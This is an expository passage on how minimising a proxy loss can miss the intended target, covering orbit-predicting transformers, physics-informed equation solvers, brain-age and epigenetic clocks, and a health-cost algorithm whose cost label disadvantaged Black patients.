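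A network that sees only the last two positions has to supply a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with a longer history has an alternative. By Kepler's first law, a planet moves on an ellipse with the star at one focus, so with the star at the origin every position (x, y) at distance r satisfies

r + e₁x + e₂y = p

The constants e₁, e₂ and p describe the ellipse. Three exact positions are enough to find them, and further positions help average out noise. The network can then predict later positions by continuing along the ellipse.

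The linear probe results matched this account. The ellipse parameters in the table include the axis lengths and orientation.

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for ellipse parameters | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicted orbits | higher | lower |

At intermediate context lengths, the results changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

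An analyst who chose the context length by prediction error would therefore choose 100 positions and get the network that represents the force less accurately. More test data of the same kind would only confirm this choice, because the long-context network does predict more accurately, unlike a wrong formula that has the lowest error by chance on a few noisy points.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves 0.2 units per step, and each recorded coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two successive positions then has noise of √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14 in each coordinate, about 70% of the distance the planet moved. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of this noise.

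Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues. Each simulation had one planet and one time interval, and every star had the same gravitational strength. The force per unit of mass therefore depended only on position, so the R² of 0.999 does not show whether a network can learn how force depends on mass. Shortening the context would also not be enough to fix the original network, because two binned positions give a planet's movement only to within about a bin, and for a planet 10 AU from the Sun, the effect of gravity over a week is about a hundredth of a bin.

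Limiting the context still gives the model a little help. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

### Later experiments

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of several designs on 100,000 simulated systems of one planet and one star. The transformers were about the same size as the original and used the same 7,000 bins. The "relative" networks predict a planet's movement relative to its star. The "pairwise" networks also receive a suggested movement, computed from the distance between the bodies and their recent motion. Some versions added a temporal loss, which trains the network's internal state to change predictably from one observation to the next.

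After measuring errors in the generated orbits, Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 25 forces per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by the cosine of the angle between them and the true directions, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement.

| Network | Squared error of orbits (AU²) | Agreement with direction of force |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.076 | 0.34 |
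| Plain, also trained on angular momentum | 0.144 | 0.36 |
| Relative | 0.203 | 0.37 |
| Relative, with temporal loss | 0.140 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise, with temporal loss | 0.144 | 0.29 |

Of the six networks, the pairwise network had the lowest orbit error and the least accurate force directions. But the network with the most accurate force directions had the second-lowest orbit error, so lower orbit error did not always go with worse force directions. The force scores come from one training run per design and vary widely between orbits. Christou and colleagues also fitted linear probes for acceleration to the four relative and pairwise networks without fine-tuning them. The probes did barely better than always predicting zero acceleration, with squared error at least 98% as large.

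Longer context can also lower error on familiar data without helping on unfamiliar data. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) retrained a network with different context lengths. Longer contexts reduced test error on systems like those in training, but error on other kinds of systems stopped falling early.

A low-error network can recover much more of the target when the task leaves fewer alternatives. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained a transformer with only 8,304 parameters on the logistic map, the rule that the next x equals rx(1 − x). The training minimised squared error in the next x and used only values of r between 2 and 3, where x settles to a single value. As r rises above 3, the true system cycles through 2 values, then 4, then 8 and so on, and eventually becomes chaotic. The network reproduced these doublings up to a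 cycle of 128 values. The spacing between successive doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687, close to the theoretical limit of 4.6692.

This network's only inputs were r and the current x, so it had no history to fit a curve to. The training data also covered the full range of x, and the rule is linear in r at any given x. Extending the rule beyond r = 3 is therefore easier than inferring a force from a list of positions.

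### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A linear probe can show that a network encodes a quantity, but the network may not use it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from it with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the network's internal state that encoded energy with the corresponding part from a different pendulum state, and ran the network for one step. The change in its prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. In a simulation of orbits under gravity, they could read the energy with an R² of 0.80, and the correlation was −0.02.

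The same replacement had a large effect when the output depended on energy. Liao and Cao fitted a new output to the pendulum network's unchanged internal features to predict the largest angle the pendulum would reach. The correlation rose to 0.97. They caution that a network may store a quantity in several places, so replacing one copy could understate how much the network uses it.

Force is more likely than energy to matter for the next position, because it is the missing term once two past positions are known. But the R² of 0.999 does not prove that the short-context network predicts orbits by computing force. A more direct test would be to replace the force value inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path turns accordingly.

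Probe results also need a baseline. For circular orbits with the range of sizes that Liu and colleagues simulated, a straight-line fit from a planet's x coordinate to the x component of the force has an R² of only 0.28. The long-context network's R² of 0.9 is much higher, so that network contains a lot of information about force even though it predicts orbits better than the short-context one. Even an untrained network can transform its inputs in ways that make force easier for a probe to recover, so the fairest baseline is the same probe applied to an untrained network.

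### Is an ellipse the wrong answer?

For one planet orbiting one star, Kepler's ellipses follow exactly from Newton's law. Liu and colleagues simulated only elliptical orbits, so a network that fits ellipses describes all of them correctly.

The two descriptions differ when something disturbs the orbit, such as a rocket engine briefly pushing the planet. The next two positions reflect the planet's new velocity, and they are the short-context network's only input. The long-context network still has up to 98 positions from the old ellipse, and its training data included no orbits that changed. Neither network would handle a heavier star well, because the star's mass never varied in training.

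Newton's law also covers more cases with less information. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats Kepler's laws as real patterns and Newton's as the deeper structure, which also made the motions of moons and comets unsurprising. It measures such gains by the combined description length of the model and the data. Orbits described as separate ellipses each need their own constants, whereas a single force law explains why they are all ellipses and how their sizes relate to their periods.

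Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that understanding comes in degrees. On this account, a system understands something about its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities compactly and supports reliable predictions. An ellipse-fitter would meet that standard for undisturbed orbits. Freeborn suggests that neural networks often have this kind of partial understanding, spread over locally reliable pieces and expressed in variables that differ from the natural ones.

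Whether the long-context network has recovered its target therefore depends on what the user wanted. It is the better choice for predicting the future positions of an undisturbed planet. A user who wants to know how the planet would respond to a push, or what force law governs it, needs a test other than the error on ordinary orbits.

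## Small residual and wrong solution in neural equation solvers

People use physics-informed neural networks to solve a differential equation that expresses a known law, whereas the orbit networks had to infer the law from data. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis proposed the method in 2019 as an alternative to conventional numerical solvers.

A network u(x, t) stands for the unknown solution, such as the temperature at position x and time t. Software can differentiate the network exactly, insert it into the equation at any point and compute the residual, which is the amount by which the two sides of the equation differ. Training minimises the sum of three mean squared errors:

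1. the residual at a chosen set of points, usually a grid
2. the error in the starting state, or initial condition
3. the error at the edges of the region, or boundary condition

Training a neural equation solver is a regression in which the equation's residual should be zero at every point. The loss is the proxy, and the target is the true solution, which training never uses. Researchers test the method on equations they can solve by other means and report the relative error, which is the root mean squared distance from the true solution divided by the root mean square of that solution. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a relative error of 1.

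### A wave that vanishes between the points

The convection equation describes a quantity that a current carries along at a constant speed β:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

In the standard test, x runs from 0 to 2π, t runs from 0 to 1, the starting state is sin x, and the values at the two ends of the x range must match. The solution is sin(x − βt), a wave that moves at speed β without changing shape. At β = 50, it travels the length of the x range about eight times by t = 1.

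The function u = 0 satisfies the equation and the boundary condition exactly. It fails only the initial condition, which adds 0.5, the average of sin²x, to the loss. A small change removes even that error. Let

u(x, t) = g(t) sin(x − βt)

where g starts at 1 and falls to 0. The residual is then g′(t) sin(x − βt). Suppose the points lie in rows 0.05 apart in time, and g falls to 0 between the first row and the second but is constant near every row. The residual is zero at every point, and so are the initial and boundary errors. The training loss is perfect, yet the function is zero for 95% of the time and its relative error is above 0.97.

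Checking the residual at new points between the first two rows would reveal the mistake. The average squared residual over the whole region is at least 1/(2 × 0.05) = 10, and a steeper drop would make it larger.

For this equation, a small residual over the whole region does guarantee a good solution. Along a line that moves with the wave, the residual is the rate at which the network's error changes, so the error at any time is the initial error plus the accumulated residual. Let L be the mean squared residual over the whole region plus the mean squared initial error. If the boundary condition holds exactly, then

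relative error ≤ 2√L

Errors can grow more in other equations. In the reaction equation ∂u/∂t = 5u(1 − u), a small error near u = 0 can grow by a factor of up to e⁵ ≈ 148 by t = 1.

Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) prove in *On the convergence of PINNs* that, for the heat equation and any number and arrangement of training points, there are networks whose training loss goes to zero while their loss over the whole region goes to infinity. In their example, the network is zero inside the region and takes the correct starting shape only at the region's edge. The proof extends to the convection, wave and Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) equations.

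The bad networks need ever larger weights, so Doumèche and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They prove that if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as points are added, the loss over the whole region approaches its minimum. For Navier–Stokes and a network with two hidden layers, the penalty strength they give is n^(−1/116) for n points. This is still 0.89 at a million points, so the theorem offers little guidance for realistic grids. The existence of bad networks also does not show that training produces them.

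### The first diagnosis

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed that training does fail in practice. They trained small networks on the convection equation from at least ten random starts per setting. At β = 20, 30 and 40, the relative error averaged 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed this to the shape of the loss. Their plots showed a loss surface around trained networks that was smooth at β = 1 and became irregular as β rose, and they concluded that the optimiser was stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. The networks were large enough to represent the solution. When the researchers trained first at a low β and raised it in stages, keeping the weights each time, the three errors fell to 0.010, 0.020 and 0.053. Solving one short time segment after another also helped.

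### The case for 64-bit arithmetic

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FP64 is All You Need* that the optimiser stops too early. Most users train these networks with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. A common implementation ends a round of updates when the change falls below 10⁻⁷. Neural network software normally uses 32-bit numbers, and the gap between 1 and the next 32-bit number is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding can therefore erase small but useful steps and cause the optimiser to stop. With 64-bit numbers, the gap is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

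Xu and colleagues' best evidence comes from a failed 32-bit run on the convection equation, which they switched to 64-bit arithmetic and continued for 2,000 iterations. The error dropped steeply, while the loss declined a little further without first rising, as it should have done if a barrier had separated the wrong solution from the right one. They describe failure as a stage that successful runs also pass through, and report that 64-bit arithmetic eliminated failure on all four of their test equations, using a grid of 101 × 101 points.

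Some of the failed 32-bit runs ended with a high loss and others with a low one. On the reaction equation, the final loss was 0.199, close to the 0.22 that an all-zero function would have with equal weights on the terms. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution develops sharp edges, it was 0.47. A user could see from the loss alone that these two runs had failed. Only the convection and wave runs reached a low loss (0.013 and 0.017, respectively) with a wrong solution.

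### The case for overfitting

Early stopping does not explain why the error in the convection example was so large relative to the loss. If the loss had been 0.013 over the whole region, with equal weights and an exact boundary match, the relative error could not have exceeded 0.23, but it was 0.76. Unless mismatches at the boundary caused the excess error, the residual must have been larger between the grid points than on them.

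*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) computed the loss at 10,000 random points not used in training and plotted the residual along the time axis. In failed runs, the training loss fell while the loss at the random points stayed high, and the residual dipped at the grid points.

The paper's clearest case is the wave equation. In 64-bit arithmetic, the neural solver succeeded on 10,201 grid points but failed on 144. The convection example is weaker because its training loss ended at about 0.1. The paper describes this as close to the global minimum, but it is only five times lower than the loss of an all-zero function.

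Their remedy penalises the slope of each error as well as its size. With R for the error at a point, the training minimises the average of

R² + (λ/2)|∇R|²

where ∇R is the gradient of R with respect to the inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A residual that falls to zero on a grid point and rises steeply on either side now adds to the loss. With this penalty, training succeeded on the 144-point wave problem, and on the convection equation even in 32-bit arithmetic. A penalty on the squared weights also rescued the convection run, but more slowly.

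The first two columns of relative errors in the table come from Xu and colleagues, and the third comes from Andersen and Matsubara. The last column gives the total number of training points without and with the penalty.

| Equation | 32-bit | 64-bit | 64-bit with slope penalty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection: ∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0 | 0.76 | 0.0072 | 0.0000054 | 10,403 / 800 |
| Reaction: ∂u/∂t = 5u(1 − u) | 0.98 | 0.050 | 0.000029 | 10,403 / 456 |
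| Wave: ∂²u/∂t² = 4 ∂²u/∂x² | 0.28 | 0.0081 | 0.00038 | 10,504 / 444 |
| Allen–Cahn: ∂u/∂t = 0.0001 ∂²u/∂x² + 5u − 5u³ | 0.97 | 0.055 | 0.00036 | 10,504 / 4,396 |

The penalised networks have the lowest error on every equation, with up to 23 times fewer points. However, the penalty is one of several differences, since the two groups also used different network sizes and software, and Andersen and Matsubara allowed up to a million iterations.

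The slope penalty gives no guarantee either, because the program evaluates it only at the chosen points. The vanishing wave is flat near every row, so its residual and the slope of its residual are both zero there, and it would still score perfectly. The penalty presumably works because the inductive bias of ordinary networks makes them unlikely to form such functions.

### Whether both explanations can hold

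Arithmetic precision limits how far the optimiser can lower the training loss, while the number of points and the penalty affect whether a low training loss carries over to the rest of the region. 64-bit arithmetic therefore helps on a dense grid, where lowering the loss further usually leads to the true solution. On a sparse grid, lowering the loss further may only fit the points more closely.

Each paper's title is too strong. The failure on 144 points shows that 64-bit arithmetic is not enough on its own. Overfitting cannot be the whole cause either, because better optimisation of the same loss on the same grid removes the failure. Andersen and Matsubara themselves make an exception for Allen–Cahn, where the training loss and the loss at fresh points both stayed high until 64-bit arithmetic fixed them.

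He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested whether higher precision helps by running the same random starts in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, counting a relative error below 0.05 as success. On the convection equation, five 32-bit runs had errors between 0.80 and 1.01. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same starts had errors of 0.045, 0.052, 0.077, 0.080 and 0.74. Only one counts as a success, but three more came close, so the count understates the improvement. On the wave equation, successes rose from four in ten to six in ten, which could easily be chance, and three starts succeeded only in 32-bit arithmetic.

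He and Yuan also varied the optimiser's stopping threshold, in training that restarted the optimiser 1,000 times. At the usual threshold of 10⁻⁷, the median convection error was about 1 in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. At 10⁻⁹ it fell to 0.72 in 32-bit and 0.31 in 64-bit, although only one run in five succeeded at either precision. This supports the view that early stopping matters, but not that higher precision alone fixes it. They did not test the slope penalty.

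### Still water in a flowing channel

A network can also reach a wrong solution without having a large residual between the training points. Liu (2026), in *Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations*, trained networks to predict the depth and velocity of water flowing around a block in a channel. The residual measured the imbalance of water and momentum in each of 1,326 small cells, at times the program redrew for every training step. All runs used 64-bit arithmetic.

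Training on the physics loss alone produced almost still water. In a flat channel, still water of uniform depth satisfies the balance in nearly every cell and fails only at the end where water flows in. The loss averages over about 100,000 combinations of cell and time, so the few at the inlet carry little weight. The all-zero solution of the convection equation likewise satisfies the equation and fails only a condition at the edge.

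Liu then added velocity measurements at random positions. The table gives errors against SRH-2D, an established river-simulation program.

| Training | Velocity error (m/s) | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 0.166 | 0.0025 |
| Physics and 50 velocities | 0.022 | 0.0042 |
| Physics and 200 velocities | 0.0077 | 0.0045 |
| 200 velocities only | 0.0100 | 0.0015 |

The average speed of the inflow was 0.19 m/s, so the physics-only network missed most of the motion. Judged on depth alone, it still did better than the two networks that combined physics with measurements, because the true depth is almost uniform. With 200 measurements, adding the physics loss cut the velocity error by 23% but tripled the depth error.

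To see why the physics loss permitted still water, Liu took the network trained on 200 velocities and scaled its flow down to zero. The physics loss rose sevenfold and the measurement loss rose 310-fold. Liu concludes that the measurements make the difference between this flow and still water far sharper. The 310-fold rise exaggerates this, because the network had fitted the measurements almost perfectly. In absolute terms, the measurement loss rose by 0.0063, about twice the 0.0034 rise in the physics loss.

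Measurements were less effective on a model of a one-kilometre stretch of the Savannah River. Adding 200 velocity measurements from the final moment reduced the velocity error at that moment from 0.60 to 0.07 m/s but increased the depth error from 0.14 to 0.18 m. Earlier in the simulated hour, the depth error was 1.8 m.

### Which remedies need the true solution

Using higher precision, raising β in stages, solving one time segment after another, and penalizing weights or slopes all work without knowledge of the solution. He and Yuan tested a term that makes predictions from overlapping stretches of time agree, which also works without that knowledge. On the convection equation, this term raised successes out of five from zero to two in 32-bit arithmetic and to three in 64-bit. A user can also compute the residual at new points without knowing the solution, and use it to detect overfitting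 and choose the strength of a penalty.

Liu's remedy requires part of the solution as training data. In the river case, Liu got good results only with the complete output of an existing solver, SRH-2D, at five points in time. With that data, the physics loss made almost no difference (the velocity error was 0.032 m/s with or without it), so the network was in effect learning to copy SRH-2D. Liu also tried generating such data with a solver built into the training, which needs no outside measurements but still involves solving the equations conventionally first.

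Checking the residual at new points would not have revealed that the still-water solution was wrong, because its residual is small almost everywhere. Its loss was higher than the correct flow's, but a user who has only the still-water network has no lower loss to compare it with. A few velocity readings from the middle of the channel would be enough to reject it.

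## Age and health-cost models whose training label is a stand-in

Researchers can check a neural equation solver against a true solution computed by other means, but some targets in medicine have no such check. A doctor can record a patient's age but not how far their brain has aged, and a hospital knows what a patient cost last year but not how much care they needed. Developers often train a regression on the quantity they can record and use its output as a stand-in for the one they want.

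### Reading health from an error

A brain-age model predicts a person's age from a brain scan, usually a magnetic resonance image (MRI). Researchers fit it to scans of healthy people and then apply it to others. The brain-age gap is the predicted age minus the actual age, so if the model predicts 66 for a 60-year-old, the gap is +6 years. Researchers in many studies interpret a positive gap as a sign of faster ageing or poor brain health.

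Training usually minimises mean squared error, and here the error is the gap between predicted and actual age. Better training therefore shrinks the quantity researchers want to interpret. A perfect model would give patients and healthy people alike a gap of zero, which would be useless for telling them apart. A model that ignored the scan and predicted 60 for everyone would also be useless, because its gap would depend only on age. The gap is informative only for a model between these extremes, and prediction error does not identify which model that is.

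Brain-age models' predictions are pulled toward the average age, so they tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the part of the gap between predicted and actual age that varies with age. The remaining gap can reflect disease, but also lifelong differences in anatomy or noise in the scan.

### More accurate models, weaker separation

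Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity for disease*, tested whether better age prediction gives a more useful gap. They used scans of 46,381 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and compared three models:

- ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on the squared coefficients, fitted to about 1,400 measurements such as regional volumes and cortical thickness
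- a transformer with 10.1 million parameters, trained on the scans themselves
- a convolutional network with 46.2 million parameters, also trained on the scans

The training set contained 27,538 people with no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis before or after the scan. For each of six disorders, including depression, epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, Schulz and colleagues matched patients with healthy people of similar age, sex, education, income, local deprivation and genetic background. They measured the separation between patients and healthy people by Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average gaps divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

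Both networks predicted age more accurately than ridge regression, but ridge regression separated patients from controls best. Ridge regression used prepared measurements and the networks used nearly raw scans, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Changes within a single type of model give better evidence. Schulz and colleagues trained the networks on more people and for longer, and picked the most accurate of several runs. All three steps improved age prediction but weakened the separation between controls and patients with depression, the largest clinical sample. Most of the other conditions showed similar patterns.

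In a second experiment, they fitted ridge regression to 5,000 people and varied the strength of the penalty. For every condition, raising the penalty above the value that predicted age best increased the age error and improved the separation. For most conditions, the penalty that gave the best separation was about 100 times the one that gave the best age prediction. Beyond some point, raising the penalty further often made the separation worse again.

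### How accuracy can discard the signal

Schulz and colleagues attribute this to how the features vary among people of the same age. Minimising squared error favours features that change with age in nearly the same way in everyone. It gives little weight to features that differ widely between people of the same age, and many signs of disease are in those features.

Suppose a model predicts age from two features, both measured in years. Feature A equals a person's age plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 2 years, and disease does not affect it. Feature B equals age plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 6 years, and disease adds 6 years to it. If people's ages vary widely, weighting each feature by the inverse of the variance of its deviation gives the lowest squared error. The weights are then 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

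| Weights on A and B | Typical age error (years) | Patients' extra gap (years) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0 and 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

The most accurate weights separate the groups a third as well as equal weights do, but this result depends on which feature the disease affects. If the disease added 6 years to feature A instead, the most accurate weights would give a d of 2.8 and equal weights would still give 0.95.

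A heavier penalty probably changed which features mattered because ridge regression shrinks the coefficients of low-variance combinations of features most. It multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient of each independent combination by S/(S + α), where α is the penalty and S is the combination's sum of squares over the training sample. With 5,000 people, a combination with variance 1 has S = 5,000, and one with variance 100 has S = 500,000. At α = 1,000, roughly the best value for age prediction, their coefficients keep 83% and 99.8% of their size. At α = 100,000, roughly the best value for separation, they keep 5% and 83%. A heavy penalty therefore leaves mainly the combinations that vary most between people, such as overall brain tissue, which affects many regional measurements together.

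At the lighter penalty, the ridge model's most important features included the volume of the pons (part of the brainstem) and the contrast between grey and white matter in one region. At the heavier penalty, the model relied more on total grey matter volume, which many brain disorders reduce. Schulz and colleagues did this analysis only for ridge regression, so whether the networks lose the signal in the same way remains untested.

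Undiagnosed illness in the training group could make the problem worse. If some supposedly healthy people have early disease, the features it affects predict age less consistently, so the model gives them even less weight.

### Ten earlier studies show no trend

*A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* (Jirsaraie, Gorelik and colleagues, 2023) found no general trade-off between accuracy and usefulness. Across 55 models from ten studies that each compared several models, the two were unrelated (β = −0.02, p = 0.73). The review rescaled accuracy within each study from 0 for the least accurate model to 1 for the most accurate. It measured usefulness as the size of the correlation between the brain-age gap and a trait such as cognition, physical health or a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

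In one of the ten studies, more accurate models were significantly less useful (β = −0.54, p = 0.04). If accuracy and usefulness were unrelated in all ten, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one result this significant, so this is weak evidence that they are negatively related.

The review and the UK Biobank experiments can both be right. The models in the review differed mainly in the kind of scan they used, and a new kind of scan can add information about both age and disease. Schulz and colleagues kept the inputs the same and varied the penalty, the amount of data and the length of training. The direction of the relationship also depends on the disease, as the two-feature example shows. In the review, models with more features tended to detect Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia better, but not most other traits.

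The null result is still a strong reason not to choose a brain-age model by its age error alone. Seven of the 20 studies that Jirsaraie and colleagues reviewed for accuracy had tested the usefulness of only their most accurate model.

### Loose fitting and what the gap should measure

Vishnu Bashyam and others suggested in 2020 that "loose fitting", or stopping a network's training before it predicts age as well as it can, could make the gap more sensitive to disease. In *From “Loose Fitting” to High-Performance, Uncertainty-Aware Brain-Age Modelling* (2021), Hahn, Fisch and colleagues objected that the model is supposed to describe the norm for healthy brains at each age. An underfitted model describes that norm badly, so part of a patient's gap may come from the model's own faults. Hahn and colleagues favoured accurate models that also account for the uncertainty of each prediction.

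Schulz and colleagues reply that their method differs from loose fitting. An undertrained network has partly random features, which may correlate with disease by chance. Their ridge models are fully trained, but the penalty limits how they can combine features, and the separation changes systematically with the penalty.

This addresses the concern about randomness better than the concern about the norm, since a heavily penalised model still predicts healthy people's ages less accurately. The finding that longer training made the networks worse at separating people with depression from those without it also looks much like an effect of loose fitting.

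How well a brain-age gap separates patients from controls is itself only a proxy for how well it measures biological age. A model trained to recognise depression might separate depressed patients from controls better than any brain-age gap, without measuring ageing at all. A lifelong difference can also show up in the gap and be mistaken for ageing. *Reconsidering Brain Age* tests this with birth weight, which cannot change as a person ages. Its models, trained on UK Biobank scans, indicated accelerated ageing in people with low birth weight, but repeated scans gave no evidence that their brains were changing faster.

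The same work found that a single measurement, the volume of the hippocampus, was more sensitive than the gap to the build-up of tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging* (2026) found that grey matter volume, adjusted for head size, performed about as well in clinical comparisons as six publicly available brain-age programs. This fits the UK Biobank result, in which the penalty that separated patients best also made the model rely on grey matter volume.

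A researcher who chooses a penalty by how well it separates patients must have their diagnoses, and could train on those directly instead. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared brain-age models with models trained directly on outcomes related to Alzheimer's disease, using scans of 1,848 people from three continents. The brain-age models had already been trained on 53,542 people, but the brain-age gap predicted the outcomes poorly, and the directly trained models did better. A brain-age network matched them only when the researchers used its internal features instead of the gap and continued training it on the outcomes.

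### Clocks read from DNA

Biologists found the same paradox in epigenetic clocks, another measure of ageing. Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and at many sites the amount of tagging changes steadily with age. An epigenetic clock is a regression, usually linear, that predicts age from the tagging at these sites. Researchers regress the predicted ages on actual age and call the residuals "age acceleration". As with the brain-age gap, they read a positive residual as a sign of faster ageing.

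Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, studied how accurate an epigenetic clock could become and how greater accuracy would affect its link with death. They used 13,661 samples, nearly all from blood. In the two cohorts they checked, the methylation sites together could account for almost all the variation in age, so a nearly perfect clock is possible in principle. They built clocks from training sets of different sizes, and the best had a root mean squared error of 2.04 years.

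Zhang and colleagues then tested whether age acceleration was linked to death in two groups of older Scots, with 600 deaths among 1,342 people. The statistical evidence for a link weakened as the training set grew. The table gives the hazard ratio, the factor by which the death rate is multiplied for every five years of age acceleration. Horvath's clock, from 2013, is widely used. The other two are the clocks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the most people, each with a different fitting method.

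| Clock | Born 1921 | Born 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) |
| Elastic net, large sample | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) |
| BLUP, large sample | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The elastic net clock supports the paradox. The BLUP clock supports it less clearly. Its hazard ratios are higher than Horvath's and miss significance only because their intervals are wider. Its predictions vary about half as much as Horvath's among people of the same age, so five years of acceleration is more unusual. Per standard deviation, its hazard ratio is about 1.13 in both groups, compared with 1.13 and 1.25 for Horvath's clock.

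The older clocks' link with death may come partly from the mix of white blood cells in a sample rather than from ageing. That mix affects the sample's methylation and is also related to mortality. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for measured cell counts, no clock's link with death remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They caution that two cohorts may be too few to detect a real association.

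A larger comparison gave less clear-cut results. In *Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults*, Mendy and Mersha (2025) applied nine clocks to blood from 2,105 Americans aged 50 or over, 998 of whom died during a median follow-up of 17.5 years. The hazard ratios are again per five years and are adjusted for factors including smoking, weight, illness and blood cell counts.

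| Clock | Training label | Correlation with age | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Age | 0.90 | 1.19 (0.92–1.53) |
| SkinBlood | Age | 0.88 | 1.03 (0.94–1.12) |
| Hannum | Age | 0.88 | 1.14 (1.04–1.24) |
| Horvath | Age | 0.82 | 1.11 (1.01–1.22) |
| GrimAge2 | Time to death | 0.82 | 1.51 (1.33–1.70) |
| PhenoAge | Age and clinical markers | 0.79 | 1.12 (1.04–1.20) |
| Lin | Age | 0.66–0.79 | 1.03 (0.97–1.09) |
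| Vidal-Bralo | Age | 0.66 | 1.10 (1.00–1.21) |
| Weidner | Age | 0.60 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |

Neither the two clocks most closely correlated with age nor the one least correlated with age significantly predicted death, so making an age clock less accurate is not enough to make it predict death. GrimAge2 and Horvath's clock have the same correlation with age, but GrimAge2 is much more strongly associated with death, which suggests that the training label matters more than how accurately a clock predicts age.

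### Training on death instead of age

GrimAge, the predecessor of GrimAge2, uses two stages of regression. The first estimates a person's smoking history and the levels of seven blood proteins from methylation. The second combines these estimates with age and sex to predict the time until death.

Bernabeu, McCartney and colleagues (2023), in *Refining epigenetic prediction of chronological and biological age*, extended this method. They gave the second stage estimates of 116 proteins as candidate predictors and trained it on 18,365 Scottish adults, of whom 1,214 had died. In other groups totalling 4,134 people and 1,653 deaths, each standard deviation of acceleration on their clock was associated with a 52% higher death rate, against 47% for GrimAge. They also built a clock for calendar age, with a median error of 2.3 years, and suggest it for forensic work. The target there is an unknown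 person's calendar age, so the age error is the right score.

Changing the label from age to a health measure brings the model closer to a health outcome but does not by itself produce a measure of biological age. Smoking raises the risk of death through many diseases, so a clock trained on deaths will use smoking as a predictor whether or not smoking speeds up ageing. A health label also does not guarantee a better clock. In the American sample, PhenoAge, trained partly on clinical markers, predicted death about as well as Hannum's age clock.

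A stand-in can also work better for some groups than for others. In the study by Mendy and Mersha, GrimAge2 had a hazard ratio of 1.55 among non-Hispanic White participants and 1.29 among Hispanic participants. The interval for the Hispanic estimate, 0.95 to 1.74, includes 1, the value for no effect.

### Predicted cost as a measure of need

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified for its programme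 patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and White patients with the same score from the software went on to cost about the same. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap arises because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower cost to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients. They calculated that removing the difference in health at equal scores would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

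They then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The three labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest, in data held out from training.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
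|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performs best on the measure it was trained to predict. A hospital that judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the one trained on cost, even though it finds the fewest chronic conditions and selects the fewest Black patients.

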